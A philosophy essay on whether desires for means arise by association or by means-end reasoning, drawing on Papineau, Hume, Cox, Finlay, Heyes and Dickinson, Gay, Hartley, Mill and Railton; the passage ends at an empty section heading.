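# Desires learned by association and desires reached by reasoning

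## Desires, means and the two ways of learning

A desire is a state of mind such as wanting a drink of water, or wanting to know what became of an old friend. Many desires are for means to something else. People want money, for example, for what it buys. Philosophers usually explain such desires by reasoning. Someone wants an end, believes that a certain thing will bring it about, and so comes to want that thing too. Psychologists who study learning describe another route. An event that reliably comes before a reward gains a value of its own, without the learner needing any belief about what causes what. Both routes can lead an agent to pursue the same thing, and an observer often cannot tell which one the agent took. Philosophers disagree about whether association produces real desires and, if it does, what they are desires for.

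In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau describes an animal that habitually passes a landmark, such as a large rock, on its way to food. After enough trips, the animal comes to want to pass the landmark "in itself". Passing the landmark then works as a reward, so it can strengthen other behaviour even when no food follows. If the food keeps failing to come, the landmark becomes neutral again.

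Papineau writes that animals come to desire the "precursors or means" to things they already desire, and the phrase covers two rather different relations. The rock that an animal passes on its way to food is a precursor of the food. It is a means only in a thin sense, because walking past it is part of the route but the rock itself contributes nothing. If someone removed the rock, the food would still be there. An animal that wanted only food, and understood this, would have a reason to keep to the route but no reason to care about the rock.

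### What counts as a desire

*Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the usual marks of desire with Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, and she still feels the urge if she can't have one right away. The thought of tea pleases her and the lack of it bothers her. She keeps thinking about it, and having it seems good to her. A further mark, from the study of learning, is that getting what one wants tends to strengthen whatever one did to get it.

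Theories of desire differ over which mark of desire is essential. On the most widely held theory it is action, so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, and an animal that merely tends to walk past a rock would count as wanting to pass it. On other theories the essential mark is pleasure or the pull on attention, and one theory identifies desire with the driving of reward-based learning. Holistic theories count a state as a desire if it has enough of the marks, though how much is enough stays vague. This is still probably the most workable standard for an animal that cannot report its pleasures, since motivation and learning can then count for more.

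Desires also differ in whether we want something for its own sake (an intrinsic desire) or as a means to something else (an instrumental desire). The same desire can be both. A father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise.

Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with a series of instrumental desires. He needs a haircut, and this morning is his last chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to talk philosophy, so he had better go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded and the day is nice, so he could walk, and so he had better put on these shoes. His desire for the shoes is a reasoned desire, because it derives from a desire for an end and a means-end belief, which is a representation that doing or having one thing will bring about another. If he cancelled the haircut, he would have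 no reason to prefer those shoes. Other things equal, a rational person's reasoned desire is stronger the more they want the end and the more useful the means seems.

An associative desire is a desire for something that gained its value by reliably preceding a reward, without an explicit belief that it causes the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a desire could form through either association or reasoning. A young child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach. If the child is aware that its mother's presence helps with these, it will want her there as a means to them. Her presence also often comes just before relief, whether or not the child has grasped the connection. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposes that learning from this pattern will tend to give the child an intrinsic desire for her presence.

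Schroeder's proposal does not follow from the definition of an associative desire. "Associative" and "reasoned" describe where a desire came from, while "intrinsic" and "instrumental" describe whether a person wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Every associative desire may turn out to be intrinsic, but someone has to argue for that.

### How association gives a landmark its value

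Classical conditioning, also called Pavlovian conditioning, links two events. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell shortly before food arrives, it comes to respond to the bell as it already responds to the sight of food. When it is hungry and hears the bell, it goes to where it expects the food. Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, describe this as learning to take one stimulus as a sign of another. What the dog does has no effect on whether the food comes.

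Instrumental conditioning links an action to its result. When a reward follows an action, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that action in the same conditions. Psychologists call the reward a reinforcer. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* defines a reinforcer as an event that, when it depends on a response, changes how often that response occurs. An animal on its way to food can undergo both kinds of conditioning at once, because it sees the rock before it gets the food, and the food rewards it for walking that way.

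Conditioned reinforcement, or secondary reinforcement, combines the two ways of learning. When a neutral event, such as the sound of a clicker, comes before a reward often enough, it can come to reward behaviour by itself. The animal will repeat an action that produces only the click. Suppose the path to the food forks some way before the rock, and turning left brings the rock into view. If the sight of the rock alone makes the animal turn left more often, the rock has become a conditioned reinforcer.

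The term describes an effect on behaviour without explaining it. In *On the origin of the reward function*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2025) describes a decision-maker as having two stores of knowledge. One holds beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. The other holds a number for how desirable each outcome is in itself, so that a fridge might get zero and the chocolate bar inside it ten. When an animal works to produce a cue that used to come before food, the cue may have acquired a positive number of its own, which would make it an end. Or its number may still be zero, and the animal may be working for it through ordinary means-end reasoning, because it expects food to follow.

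On a widely used account, this kind of learning is driven by reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent receives, or newly expects, and the reward it expected before. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, borrows an illustration from weather forecasting. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday. If on Tuesday she puts the chance at 60%, she can lower Monday's figure then, instead of waiting until Saturday to correct it.

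The same thing can happen on the path to the food. On the first trips, the food is a surprise. As the animal learns to expect it, reaching the feeding place becomes less surprising. The surprise now comes earlier, when the rock appears and the animal's expectation of food rises (provided nothing before the rock has already signalled the food). That rise is itself a prediction error, and it strengthens whatever the animal did just before, so the rock can act as a reward. If the food then stops coming, each visit turns out worse than expected, and over repeated trips the rock loses the value it had gained. The learning rule needs only a running estimate of how good things are about to be, with no record of why. There is a good deal of evidence that brains do something similar. Haas reports that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows an algorithm of this type.

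Haas also draws a distinction that complicates the phrase "in itself". In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by reward, the *reward* of a state is its intrinsic desirability. Its *expected value* is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward, given how the agent acts, with later reward counting for less. Grinding coffee beans almost certainly has no reward, but it has expected value because it is a step toward coffee. In these terms, the rock has a high expected value, which amounts to a forecast of food. But the animal may have no access to what the forecast is about, only to the fact that the rock is good. People who call the acquired want intrinsic tend to be thinking of how it works in the animal now, while people who call it instrumental tend to be thinking of what its value is an estimate of.

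### What an explicit belief is

A reasoned desire requires a means-end belief, so which desires count as reasoned depends on which states count as beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept the main ideas of the representational view, on which believing something means having a representation of it that plays the right role. The believer can call up the representation for relevant inferences and use it in deliberating about means to ends. The belief is explicit if a representation with that content is actually present. A chess computer may almost always try to get its queen out early because of how its many specific strategies work together, although nothing in its program has the content "get the queen out early".

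Papineau uses a primate to show what information in this merely embodied form cannot do. The primate is disposed to shake apple trees when it is hungry and to throw any handy apples at predators when it feels threatened. In a sense, it knows that shaking trees produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators. If a predator turns up when there are no apples on the ground, the obvious solution is to shake a tree. But these two dispositions alone will not get the animal to do it, because hunger sets off the shaking and predators do not.

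Beliefs are free, or nearly free, of this sort of restriction. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls them "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief, combined with suitable further beliefs, can help someone infer almost any other. He contrasts them with states that supply information to one narrow process and are otherwise isolated. For example, speakers of a language can very consistently sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They plausibly draw on stored information about the grammar to do this, yet they cannot state its rules or reason from them.

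Stich's second characteristic of beliefs is that people normally have conscious access to them. Psychologists often use "explicit" for conscious recollection, but for means-end belief the word concerns what a representation can combine with, so an animal might have explicit beliefs whatever its conscious life is like. An explicit belief also does not have to resemble a sentence. Some philosophers think that beliefs are structured more like maps, and an animal with a mental map of the rock, the stream and the feeding place could use it to reach the food from a side it had never tried.

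In the landmark case, then, we should ask what else the animal can do with the information that food lies beyond the rock. Suppose it learns somewhere else that a dangerous rival now follows the same food. An animal that explicitly believes food lies beyond the rock could infer that it should now avoid the rock. An animal that is only disposed to head for the rock when hungry would have to find out by meeting the rival there.

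Papineau and Heyes doubt that a sharp line between rational and associative processes helps much in studying animals. They argue that a conditioned animal embodies the information that a certain action in certain conditions leads to a reward, and that this information combines with a drive and a perception much as premises do in a practical inference. If rational thought means thought without limits on what it can infer, perhaps only humans using language come close to it. They would rather ask which mechanisms an animal has and which inferences each allows. This is a fair objection to treating belief as all or nothing, but it leaves open the narrower question of whether the animal's information about the rock and the food can combine with other things it knows and wants, or only with the hunger under which the animal acquired it.

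### Three readings of the landmark case

The animal hurrying towards the rock may have a reasoned desire. If so, it wants food, explicitly believes that the way past the rock leads to food, and wants to pass the rock for that reason alone, as Papineau wanted his shoes. This reading requires the most of the animal, which must represent both the outcome and the link to it, and then combine them. The rock can reward other behaviour even when no food follows, but this may still fit the reading, because an animal that has always found food after the rock might well go on expecting it for a while.

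Papineau attributes an associative desire to the animal, though elsewhere he sometimes puts "desire" in quotation marks. The animal wants to pass the rock, which has gained value by reliably coming before food. The animal must represent the rock and act in order to reach it, but it needs no explicit belief that the rock, or passing it, brings about the food.

Alternatively, the animal may have no desire for the rock at all. Its walking may be a habit, a response that a stimulus triggers directly, with no representation of the outcome. The sight of the path would set off the walking, and the rock would just be beside the path. The rock may still reward new behaviour, through conditioned (or secondary) reinforcement, but this does not show that the animal desires it. Papineau and Heyes note that such reinforcement may only link a stimulus to an urge to respond, "detached from any expectation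 of reward". The sight of the rock could strengthen the animal's tendency to turn left at the fork, even if the animal never turns left in order to see the rock. To distinguish an associative desire from a habit, an observer would need evidence that the animal represents the rock as something to reach.

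## The view that wanting a means requires a belief

Many philosophers hold that an animal can want to pass the rock as a means to food only if it believes that going that way leads to food. They can allow that an animal without the belief might walk past the rock out of habit, or might want to pass it for its own sake, but neither would be wanting a means. On this view, a desire for a means depends on a belief about what the means will do, so an animal that loses the belief also loses the desire.

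### Hume on losing the belief

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the view its classic form in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. People who expect pleasure or pain from an object feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they take to be the object's causes and effects. Reasoning finds these connections and so directs the feeling, but it supplies none of the motivation. Someone who cared about neither a cause nor its effect would not be moved by learning that one produces the other.

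Hume writes that a person wills some actions only as means, supposing that they will cause something desired. Once the person discovers that the supposition is false, the actions "must become indifferent" to that person. He compares this mistake about an action's effects with a mistake about a fruit's taste. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent stops longing for it when convinced that it won't.

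Suppose Papineau's animal sees from a hilltop that a flood has carried off the food beyond the rock. If it wanted to pass the rock only as a means to the food, and it understands what it has seen, it should lose interest in the rock at once. If the rock had gained value by association, the animal should stay drawn to it for a while, because that value falls only as the animal goes there and finds no food. This difference in timing is the best reason to take Hume's claim seriously, because a desire that disappears along with a belief, before any further experience of the thing desired, almost certainly depended on that belief.

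Hume also requires only a supposition that one thing causes another, which need not be reached by argument. Elsewhere he held that both people and animals come to expect effects from causes through habit. So an animal could learn from repeated trips that a path leads to food and still have a reasoned desire to take it, as long as the desire continues to depend on what the animal has learned.

### How motivation gets from the end to the means

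Hume doesn't make clear what the spreading of a feeling consists in. The desire for the end and the means-end belief may together produce a new, separate desire for the means. Constitutivists think instead that the desire for the means consists, at least in part, of that desire and belief. Michael Smith, the philosopher who has done most to defend this view, wrote in 2004 that instrumental desires are "nothing over and above" the desires and beliefs that explain them. In *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, Cox (2020) reports that philosophers widely accept constitutivism and asks whether they have good reasons to.

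Cox gives the example of Jane, who wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise will keep her healthy, and so wants to exercise. According to a popular argument, if Jane has this desire and this belief and is fully rational, she necessarily wants to exercise. The best explanation of this necessity, on this argument, is that her wanting to exercise consists of the desire, the belief and her rationality.

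Cox objects that "fully rational" has two possible meanings and that the argument fails on both. It may mean that Jane meets every requirement of rationality. But wanting to exercise is one of the things she has to do to meet them, so it is part of what makes her fully rational and cannot consist of her being fully rational. Similarly, paying your taxes is part of obeying the law and does not consist of obeying it. Or the term may mean only that Jane is disposed to meet the requirements and nothing stands in her way. She would then very likely come to want to exercise, but at most a law of nature would guarantee this, and the argument requires a stronger kind of necessity.

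Cox prefers a more modest argument, which starts from the observation that instrumental desires come and go with the beliefs and desires they are based on. If Jane's desire to exercise were a separate state, it would play no role, because a rational person who wants health and thinks exercise will bring it is already disposed to act as if she wanted to exercise. It would also give her more mental states than she needs.

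Cox gives most weight to what happens when the belief or the desire for the end disappears. If constitutivism is true, the desire for the means must disappear too, because it has lost one of its parts. If the desire for the means were a separate effect, something would have to keep it dependent on its causes. That is possible, just as a light stays on only while its switch is on. But we would expect this dependence to fail sometimes, leaving "stray" instrumental desires that outlast their causes. According to Cox, no one has observed any.

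This claim is open to doubt, because a man who saved for years to buy a house might still want his savings to grow after he has bought it. A constitutivist can answer that he now wants the savings for their own sake, and that Cox's principle covers only people who want something merely as a means. But if every desire that outlives its purpose counts as a new intrinsic desire, no observation could reveal a leftover instrumental desire, and the failure to find one is no longer evidence for constitutivism. Cox describes constitutivism as an empirical hypothesis, so he needs an independent way to tell a leftover instrumental desire from a new intrinsic one. Knowing how the desire arose would help, and association with reward is an obvious possible origin. Constitutivists therefore have some reason to hope that association produces real desires.

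In *Motivation to the Means*, Stephen Finlay goes further than Cox and argues that we can act without any desire for the means. In his example, he wants a soda, so he puts coins into a vending machine. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had wondered why thirst, which might well move someone to drink, should also move them to put a coin in a slot. He and Christine Korsgaard concluded that desire alone cannot explain this, and that some of the motivation must come from reason, through recognising that one ought to take the means to one's ends. If instead human minds simply happened to turn a desire and a belief into motivation towards the means, another mind might just as easily turn them into motivation to do things it knew would frustrate its ends, and our own good sense would be a matter of luck.

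Finlay replies by asking what a desire for an end could motivate if it did not motivate taking the means. A desire to drink can motivate drinking, but many desires are not for actions. A father who wants his children to be happy cannot "do" their being happy, so if his desire motivates him to do anything, it motivates him to bring about their happiness. To believe that something is a means to their happiness is just to believe that it would help to bring it about. So in being motivated towards the end, he is already motivated towards whatever he believes to be a means, and he needs no further reasoning to connect the two. Putting a coin in a slot seems remote from thirst only when we describe it that way, and if you asked Finlay what he was doing at the machine, he would probably say that he was getting a drink.

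Finlay accounts for desires that never lead to action by finding motivation in mental activity. He imagines Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife but never does anything to show it. When someone offers Jason a job abroad, he may briefly count the distance from her as a reason to refuse. Weighing that reason is already a small effort to protect what he wants. Looking for a means is another such effort, so a person can be motivated towards means they have not yet found. Beliefs direct this activity. Once a thirsty person has found a vending machine, continuing to seek a soda means putting in their coins, unless they are collector's coins the person would rather keep.

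Cox and Finlay differ over whether there is a desire for the means. Cox holds that there is, though it is not a separate state, while Finlay holds that the desire for the end can be enough to motivate the action. The means acquires no value of its own on either account, whereas Papineau's animal comes to want to pass the rock "in itself".

Finlay admits that his explanation fails if desire is not essentially motivational. Most philosophers since Hume have assumed that it is, but Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this assumption the main dogma about desire. The main rival theory holds that to desire something is to see it as good in some way, which a person might do without being moved to act.

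It is also unclear how much belief Finlay's account requires. Forming an intention helps people get what they want, but he doubts that they do it because they believe a proposition to that effect. He finds it more plausible that they just know how to go about it, and he counts this know-how as a means-belief. If know-how is enough there, it isn't obvious why an animal that knows its way past the rock to the food should need anything more. Finlay may have shown that motivation towards a means requires some grasp of what leads to what, but he has not shown that it requires an explicit belief of the kind that can combine freely with whatever else the animal knows.

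### A test for belief and desire

Researchers cannot ask an animal what it believes, and they cannot read its beliefs directly from its behaviour. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. An animal that stays away from the rock may not want food, or it may want food and think the food is somewhere else.

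In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend their 1990 proposal for getting around this difficulty. They argue that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from a rational interaction between a belief about what the action brings about and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test this by changing the belief or the desire and checking whether the action changes as it should.

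In the rock example, the experimenter might let the animal discover that the food has moved, or she might leave the food in place and make it repellent, for instance by pairing it with illness. Psychologists call the second method outcome devaluation. They make a reward unattractive after training and then check whether the agent still acts to get it. In either case, an animal that was acting on a belief and a desire should stop going past the rock. It should stop before making any more disappointing trips, because otherwise the change might only reflect a weakened habit.

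The part of the test that concerns belief is in effect an experimental version of Hume's indifference claim. Passing it would show that the animal had been taking the path to get the food, though the animal might also have grown fond of the rock.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a hypothesis about an animal's beliefs in isolation, because a researcher can always keep the hypothesis and give up some background assumption when the result looks wrong. They also thought that the criterion neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. For example, chicks may keep running towards a food bowl even when running makes them lose the food, but if they still get it about 30% of the time, that may be enough to sustain a belief that running works. Finally, they doubted that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only through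 practical reasoning, so an action that fails the test might still be a sign of beliefs or desires.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, gives a more general reason not to fix a criterion in advance. (Intentionality is the philosophers' word for how beliefs, desires and other mental states are about something.) Before anyone understood atomic structure, people identified gold by its colour, density and hardness. If they had defined gold by these properties, they would have decided what gold was before comparing the samples. Allen recommends that researchers studying minds likewise begin with rough ideas and refine them by comparing species.

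Heyes and Dickinson accept that a failed test is not decisive. When an action does not change, it may not depend on a belief and a desire, or the experimenter may have manipulated the wrong thing. In their own example, making hungry rats thirsty changed how they worked for sugar solution only if the rats had previously tasted it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson therefore claim that the criterion is useful in practice, not that it is logically conclusive.

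But they add that researchers "cannot afford to be too cautious". People explain almost anything by beliefs and desires, even a sunflower's turning towards the light, and such explanations are very hard to dislodge. Evolution also fits animals' behaviour to their usual surroundings, so it will look rational there whatever produces it. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the only way to tell whether beliefs and desires produce the behaviour is to study animals where the usual relations between actions and outcomes no longer hold. They also ask how anyone could know that a predator's mental image of its prey represented anything to the predator if the image could not control behaviour that made sense given its content.

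This seems right as a rule about evidence. If researchers never accept that an animal has failed, their claim that one has passed means little. But a rule for when to credit an animal with beliefs need not also be an account of what beliefs are, and Allen's point about gold applies to anyone who treats the rule as such an account. An animal that fails may have information that guides some of its behaviour but not the rest.

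### Conditioning that works through beliefs

In 2009 the psychologists Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued that conditioning in people depends on belief, even though it looks like a clear case of learning without it. According to *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes*, propositional accounts such as theirs hold that experiencing two stimuli together can affect behaviour only after the person has formed a belief about how the stimuli are related.

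*A Patchier Picture Still* explains how such a belief differs from an association. An association reflects how often someone has encountered two things close together. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after reading "bread" than after "window", presumably because they more often come across butter with bread. A proposition, such as "Dan loves George", also specifies how the things are related. Someone who believes this, and learns that Dan has bought a present for the only person he loves, can infer that the present is for George. An association between Dan and George would not support this inference.

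People can also form more than one belief about the same events. Suppose they hear a tone sixteen times, and eight of those times they also get an electric shock. They may correctly conclude both that the tone and the shock sometimes occur together and that the tone is a poor predictor of the shock. How much they dislike the tone may depend on the first belief, and how strongly they expect a shock may depend on the second. If so, they could dislike the tone without strongly expecting a shock, even though both responses work through beliefs. Psychologists who overlook this possibility might take the difference as a sign that the dislike comes from a separate associative process.

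If conditioning works through beliefs, simply telling people what follows what should be able to produce the same effects. López, Alonso and Luque (2016) tested whether people could act on such instructions under time pressure in *Rapid Top-Down Control of Behavior Due to Propositional Knowledge*. Other psychologists think two processes are involved. *Learning via instructions about observations* describes a theory in which repeated pairings can build fear through the amygdala without conscious processing, while instructions work only through conscious processing in the cortex. Instructions should then have a weaker effect than real pairings on automatic signs of fear, such as physiological responses.

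This disagreement is hard to test decisively. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* points out that a propositional theorist can explain an extra effect of real pairings by saying that experience makes people more confident of what they were told. An associative theorist can also accommodate either result. Until theorists on both sides make more specific predictions, many findings that fit the propositional account will also fit the associative one.

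The propositional account challenges the idea that people acquire desires by association without any belief. Even if it fully succeeded, it would not show whether those desires are for means, or that every desire for a means rests on a means-end belief. The beliefs it invokes include "A predicts B" as well as "A causes B", and only a causal belief gives anyone a reason to bring about A in order to get B. A farmer who wants rain, and knows that a falling barometer predicts it, has no reason to push the needle down. If he nonetheless became fond of falling needles, his fondness would depend on a belief, but he would not want the needle to fall as a means to rain.

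### Animals and infants

Critics of the belief requirement say that it is too strict. A rat works for food and a baby wants its mother, but it seems far-fetched to credit either with premises and conclusions. If means-end beliefs require language, the requirement implies that rats and babies never want anything as a means.

Defenders can reply that a belief need not resemble a sentence, so a means-end belief only has to represent that one thing would make a difference to whether another happens. It need not include a general law of cause and effect, which most adults couldn't supply either. Someone can knock a ball out of a tree with a stick without knowing any mechanics. An animal might store the information in something more like a diagram than a sentence, with arrows from causes to effects, and work out what to do by tracing the arrows back from what it wants. The animal also doesn't have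 to reflect on its reasons, as long as its behaviour would change if it learned that the connection no longer held, which is what Heyes and Dickinson proposed to test.

The information has to include more than what followed the animal's own past actions. The animal should also be able to learn what leads to what by watching, and then use this to take an action it has never taken before.

Some animals plausibly meet this standard, but impressive behaviour alone doesn't show that they do. In one troop of about a thousand rhesus monkeys, a single monkey opened coconuts by carrying them to a concrete dock and tossing them onto it in a particular way. It may have understood that the hard surface would crack the shell, or it may have learned the sequence by trial and error, with each step becoming rewarding because it led to the next.

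Defenders of the view can respond to the case of infants in two ways. They can say that a baby has a simple belief that its mother's presence brings relief. Or they can say that it has no such belief and wants her for her own sake, not as a means, so it needs no means-end belief. The second answer is a natural thing to say about babies, but it does not explain where the desire comes from. It may come from association, as Schroeder proposes.

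## The view that association passes desire from end to means

Schroeder's proposal about the child and its mother revives an old idea. In the eighteenth century, several English writers argued, with money as their favourite example, that people come to love many things for their own sake only because those things once brought them something else.

### Gay, Hartley and Mill on the love of money

John Gay (a clergyman, not the poet of the same name) put the idea forward in 1731, in a short, anonymous essay printed as a preface to another man's book. According to The Victorian Web's *Utilitarianism as Part of the English Moral Philosophical Tradition*, Gay was taking up a problem left by John Locke, who had denied that people are born with any ideas, including moral ones. People often approve of a virtuous action as soon as they see it, even if they can give no reason and stand to gain nothing.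 Some philosophers attributed this to an inborn moral sense, but Gay thought the desire for happiness and the effects of experience could explain it. Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, argues that Gay was also the first modern philosopher to make universal happiness the aim of moral action, and so the first utilitarian.

According to Gay, when people perceive or imagine that something will promote their happiness, they attach pleasure to it. The thing and the pleasure then stay joined in their minds, even after they have forgotten what first connected them. People start out wanting money for what it buys, for example, but later they connect money with happiness directly, and having money becomes "a real end". Gay adds that the connection can last in people's minds long after the thing has stopped promoting their happiness.

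This process begins with a thought about usefulness, so Gay's miser starts with something like a reasoned desire. Association then sustains the desire after the thought has gone. Papineau's claim is bolder, because his animal comes to want to pass the rock without ever thinking that doing so is useful. Someone could accept Gay's account of misers and still hold that every desire for a means starts from a belief. Gay's account is also consistent with Hume, who said only that people lose interest in what they want merely as a means.

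The physician David Hartley took the idea from Gay and built a general theory of the mind on it in *Observations on Man* (1749). Hartley argued that when sensations repeatedly occur together, each comes to call up traces of the others, and so the pleasures of the senses pass to whatever regularly accompanies them. He tried to explain ambition, affection for others and the love of virtue by this process. He compared the resulting feelings to a medicine with so many ingredients that nobody can taste any one of them. Someone who looks inward may therefore find a simple love of virtue and no trace of the many pleasures that formed it.

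If Hartley is right, the fact that a desire feels basic is no evidence that it is inborn. He also challenged those who believed in a moral instinct to produce moral judgements that did not depend on earlier associations. The test is unfair because anyone old enough to voice a moral judgement has already had years of praise and punishment, so his opponents could fail it even if the instinct existed.

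John Stuart Mill used the same idea to answer an objection in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He had claimed that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and critics replied that some people desire virtue too. Mill agreed, but said that for these people virtue has become part of their happiness. He compared virtue with money, which he said is in itself no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and is worth only what it will buy. Yet the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for the things it buys decline. People then want money as part of the end. Virtue likewise attracts people at first because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and through this association they can come to want it as a good in itself.

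But Mill also said that by happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, and a chest of coins is neither. At most, the miser's enjoyment of having the coins could be part of his happiness. In that case he seems to want the coins for the sake of the enjoyment, and money is still a means, though to a new end. Later in the chapter Mill claims that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. If that is true, wanting money for itself consists in finding it pleasant, and the pleasure is not a further thing the miser uses money to get. Mill's position therefore depends on whether people can want something without finding it pleasant at all.

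### The primate and the apple tree

Papineau's version uses neither Gay's thought about usefulness nor Mill's pleasures. It starts with drives, such as hunger, which he takes to be states whose purpose is to get an animal to do things that promote a certain outcome. The animal can come to want something that it regularly meets on the way to a drive's goal. Getting that thing then rewards whatever the animal did just before, and the animal becomes disposed to do the same again whenever it wants the thing. This disposition depends on the acquired desire and may have nothing to do with the original drive.

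Papineau illustrates why this matters with a primate that shakes apple trees only when it is hungry, so it does not shake one when it needs apples to throw at a predator. The animal has no way to reason from needing apples to an action that would supply them.

The primate could acquire a third disposition, to shake trees when threatened, but only in limited ways. Natural selection could produce it if some of the primate's ancestors had happened to shake trees when they saw predators and had survived as a result. Trial and error could produce it if the primate itself had happened to do the same and survived. Classical conditioning would not help much. A dog that has learned to approach when it hears a bell still approaches in order to eat, whereas the primate has to do for safety what it already does for food.

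An acquired desire for apples can lead the primate to shake a tree when it sees a predator. When the primate is hungry, having apples at hand regularly comes before eating, so it comes to want apples at hand. Its success in getting them by shaking trees then disposes it to shake trees whenever it wants apples. If the sight of a predator also makes it want apples, it will shake the tree. It never needs to represent that shaking trees repels predators. Papineau is willing to call this an inference, because the animal has put two pieces of information together to reach a third, though it has done so by combining dispositions. He gives the same explanation for why rats that have learned to get sugar solution when hungry can later work for it when thirsty.

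Much of the argument depends on predators also making the primate want apples. Papineau does not say in this case why they would. Presumably, having apples within reach has often come before a predator's retreat, so apples have gained value under threat as well. But hunger and fear must also produce the same desire. If hunger made the primate want apples to eat and fear made it want apples to throw, and these were separate states, its training in shaking trees would remain attached to the first. The link works only if the animal simply wants apples, whichever drive triggers the desire. This gives Papineau a better reason for saying that the animal wants apples in themselves than the fact that apples can act as a reward.

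Natural selection could also produce such a desire. Papineau points out that it could have made primates want apples when threatened, because of what happened to ancestors who met predators, and could separately have made them shake trees when they want apples, because of what happened to ancestors who were short of food. A primate with both dispositions would shake a tree at the sight of a predator even if none of its ancestors had ever done so. The desire for apples therefore connects fear to shaking, wherever that desire came from. Association matters because it can give an animal desires that suit its own surroundings, which may differ from those of its ancestors.

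Learned desires of this kind also have limits. As an illustration only, Papineau tells a second-hand story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire, where they burst open, and the monkeys ate the flesh. The monkeys did not learn to put coconuts in the fire themselves, because a reward strengthens what an animal did shortly before it, and they had only been sitting and watching. A monkey with an explicit belief that fire opens coconuts could have reasoned that it should put one in the fire.

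Papineau suggests that association might overcome even this limit in an animal that tends to copy others. If the copier also felt a faint version of another animal's satisfaction, watching that animal succeed would reward the copier for its inclination to copy. He admits that this is speculation.

### Learning what to want

Papineau explains where an acquired desire comes from but says less about what kind of state it is. The philosopher Peter Railton addresses this in a chapter of the collection that Lauria and Deonna edited. On his account, a desire begins with some degree of positive feeling, or affect, towards the idea of something. This feeling produces an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, and a corresponding degree of motivation to bring it about. The feeling then tends to strengthen if experience exceeds the expectation and to weaken if experience falls short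 of it.

The process resembles learning from reward prediction error, except that Railton treats the tendency to revise as part of the desire itself. He thinks belief has a similar structure. A believer has some degree of confidence that things are a certain way, expects them to be so, and becomes more or less confident depending on what happens.

His main example is a lawyer who has long wanted to become a partner in a leading New York firm. She succeeds ahead of schedule but is not satisfied, and says she has learned that this isn't the life she wants. On the usual view, she wanted a satisfying life, believed that being a partner would provide it, and has learned only that it doesn't. Her desire to be a partner was instrumental, and she lost it when she lost the belief it depended on. Her desires have been corrected only in the way Hume described.

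Railton replies that desires can be mistaken in a way that beliefs are not. He finds the point in Hume himself, who observed that people may be fully convinced that a distant good is greater and still prefer a lesser one close at hand. These people have no false belief for experience to correct, so if they come to care more about the distant good, the strength of their desire has to change. According to Railton, Hume thought that sympathy with other people, or with our own future selves, could help cause this change.

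Railton answers the objection that desires cannot be learned because they are neither true nor false. He points out that degrees of confidence are neither true nor false either, yet people can learn them. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain has not said anything false if the day stays dry, but over many days she can learn to be more or less confident. Similarly, a desire might become better or worse proportioned to how good its object is.

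This answers the objection, but it does not show that the lawyer's case is one of learning in desire. Her expectation that partnership would satisfy her looks a lot like a belief, so a defender of the usual view could say that her belief changed first and her desire followed. We would need a case in which her desire changes but her beliefs about the job do not. Suppose that before her promotion every partner had told her how dull the work was, and she had believed them and still longed for the job. After a year of doing it she no longer wants it, although she has learned nothing about it that she did not already believe. This seems quite possible, and it is hard to describe as a change of belief alone. A defender could insist that she had not fully believed the partners, but would then need some evidence of this besides her continued desire for the job.

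Railton's account also allows for new intrinsic desires. Adults want many things for their own sake that they did not want as infants, and on his view this is because they come to see new things in a favourable light. He counts such a change as learning only if it responds to relevant evidence and the new desire corresponds to something of genuine value. An advertisement that shows a watch beside attractive, confident people may make a viewer want the watch without teaching them anything. If they buy it and feel no different, their disappointment gives them a chance to correct the desire.

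The case of the animal that wants to pass the rock is less clear. The animal has responded to good evidence, because food does come after the rock. Its expectation is also accurate if "beneficial" includes what follows from a thing. But if it wants to pass the rock for its own sake, it seems to have mistaken a sign of something good for something good. Railton's examples mostly avoid this difficulty because they concern things, such as a job, whose value people can discover by experiencing them.

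Railton draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting to show that favourable feeling and motivation are separate parts of desire. The two usually go together. Dogs still want to eat when a feeding tube keeps their stomachs full, apparently because they like eating and not because they need food. But some addicts crave a drug intensely after it has stopped giving them any euphoria. This evidence counts against Mill, whose argument requires that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant be the same. If wanting can continue without liking, the miser may crave money that gives him no pleasure, and Mill can't explain that desire by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness.

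### Why some acquired desires do not fade

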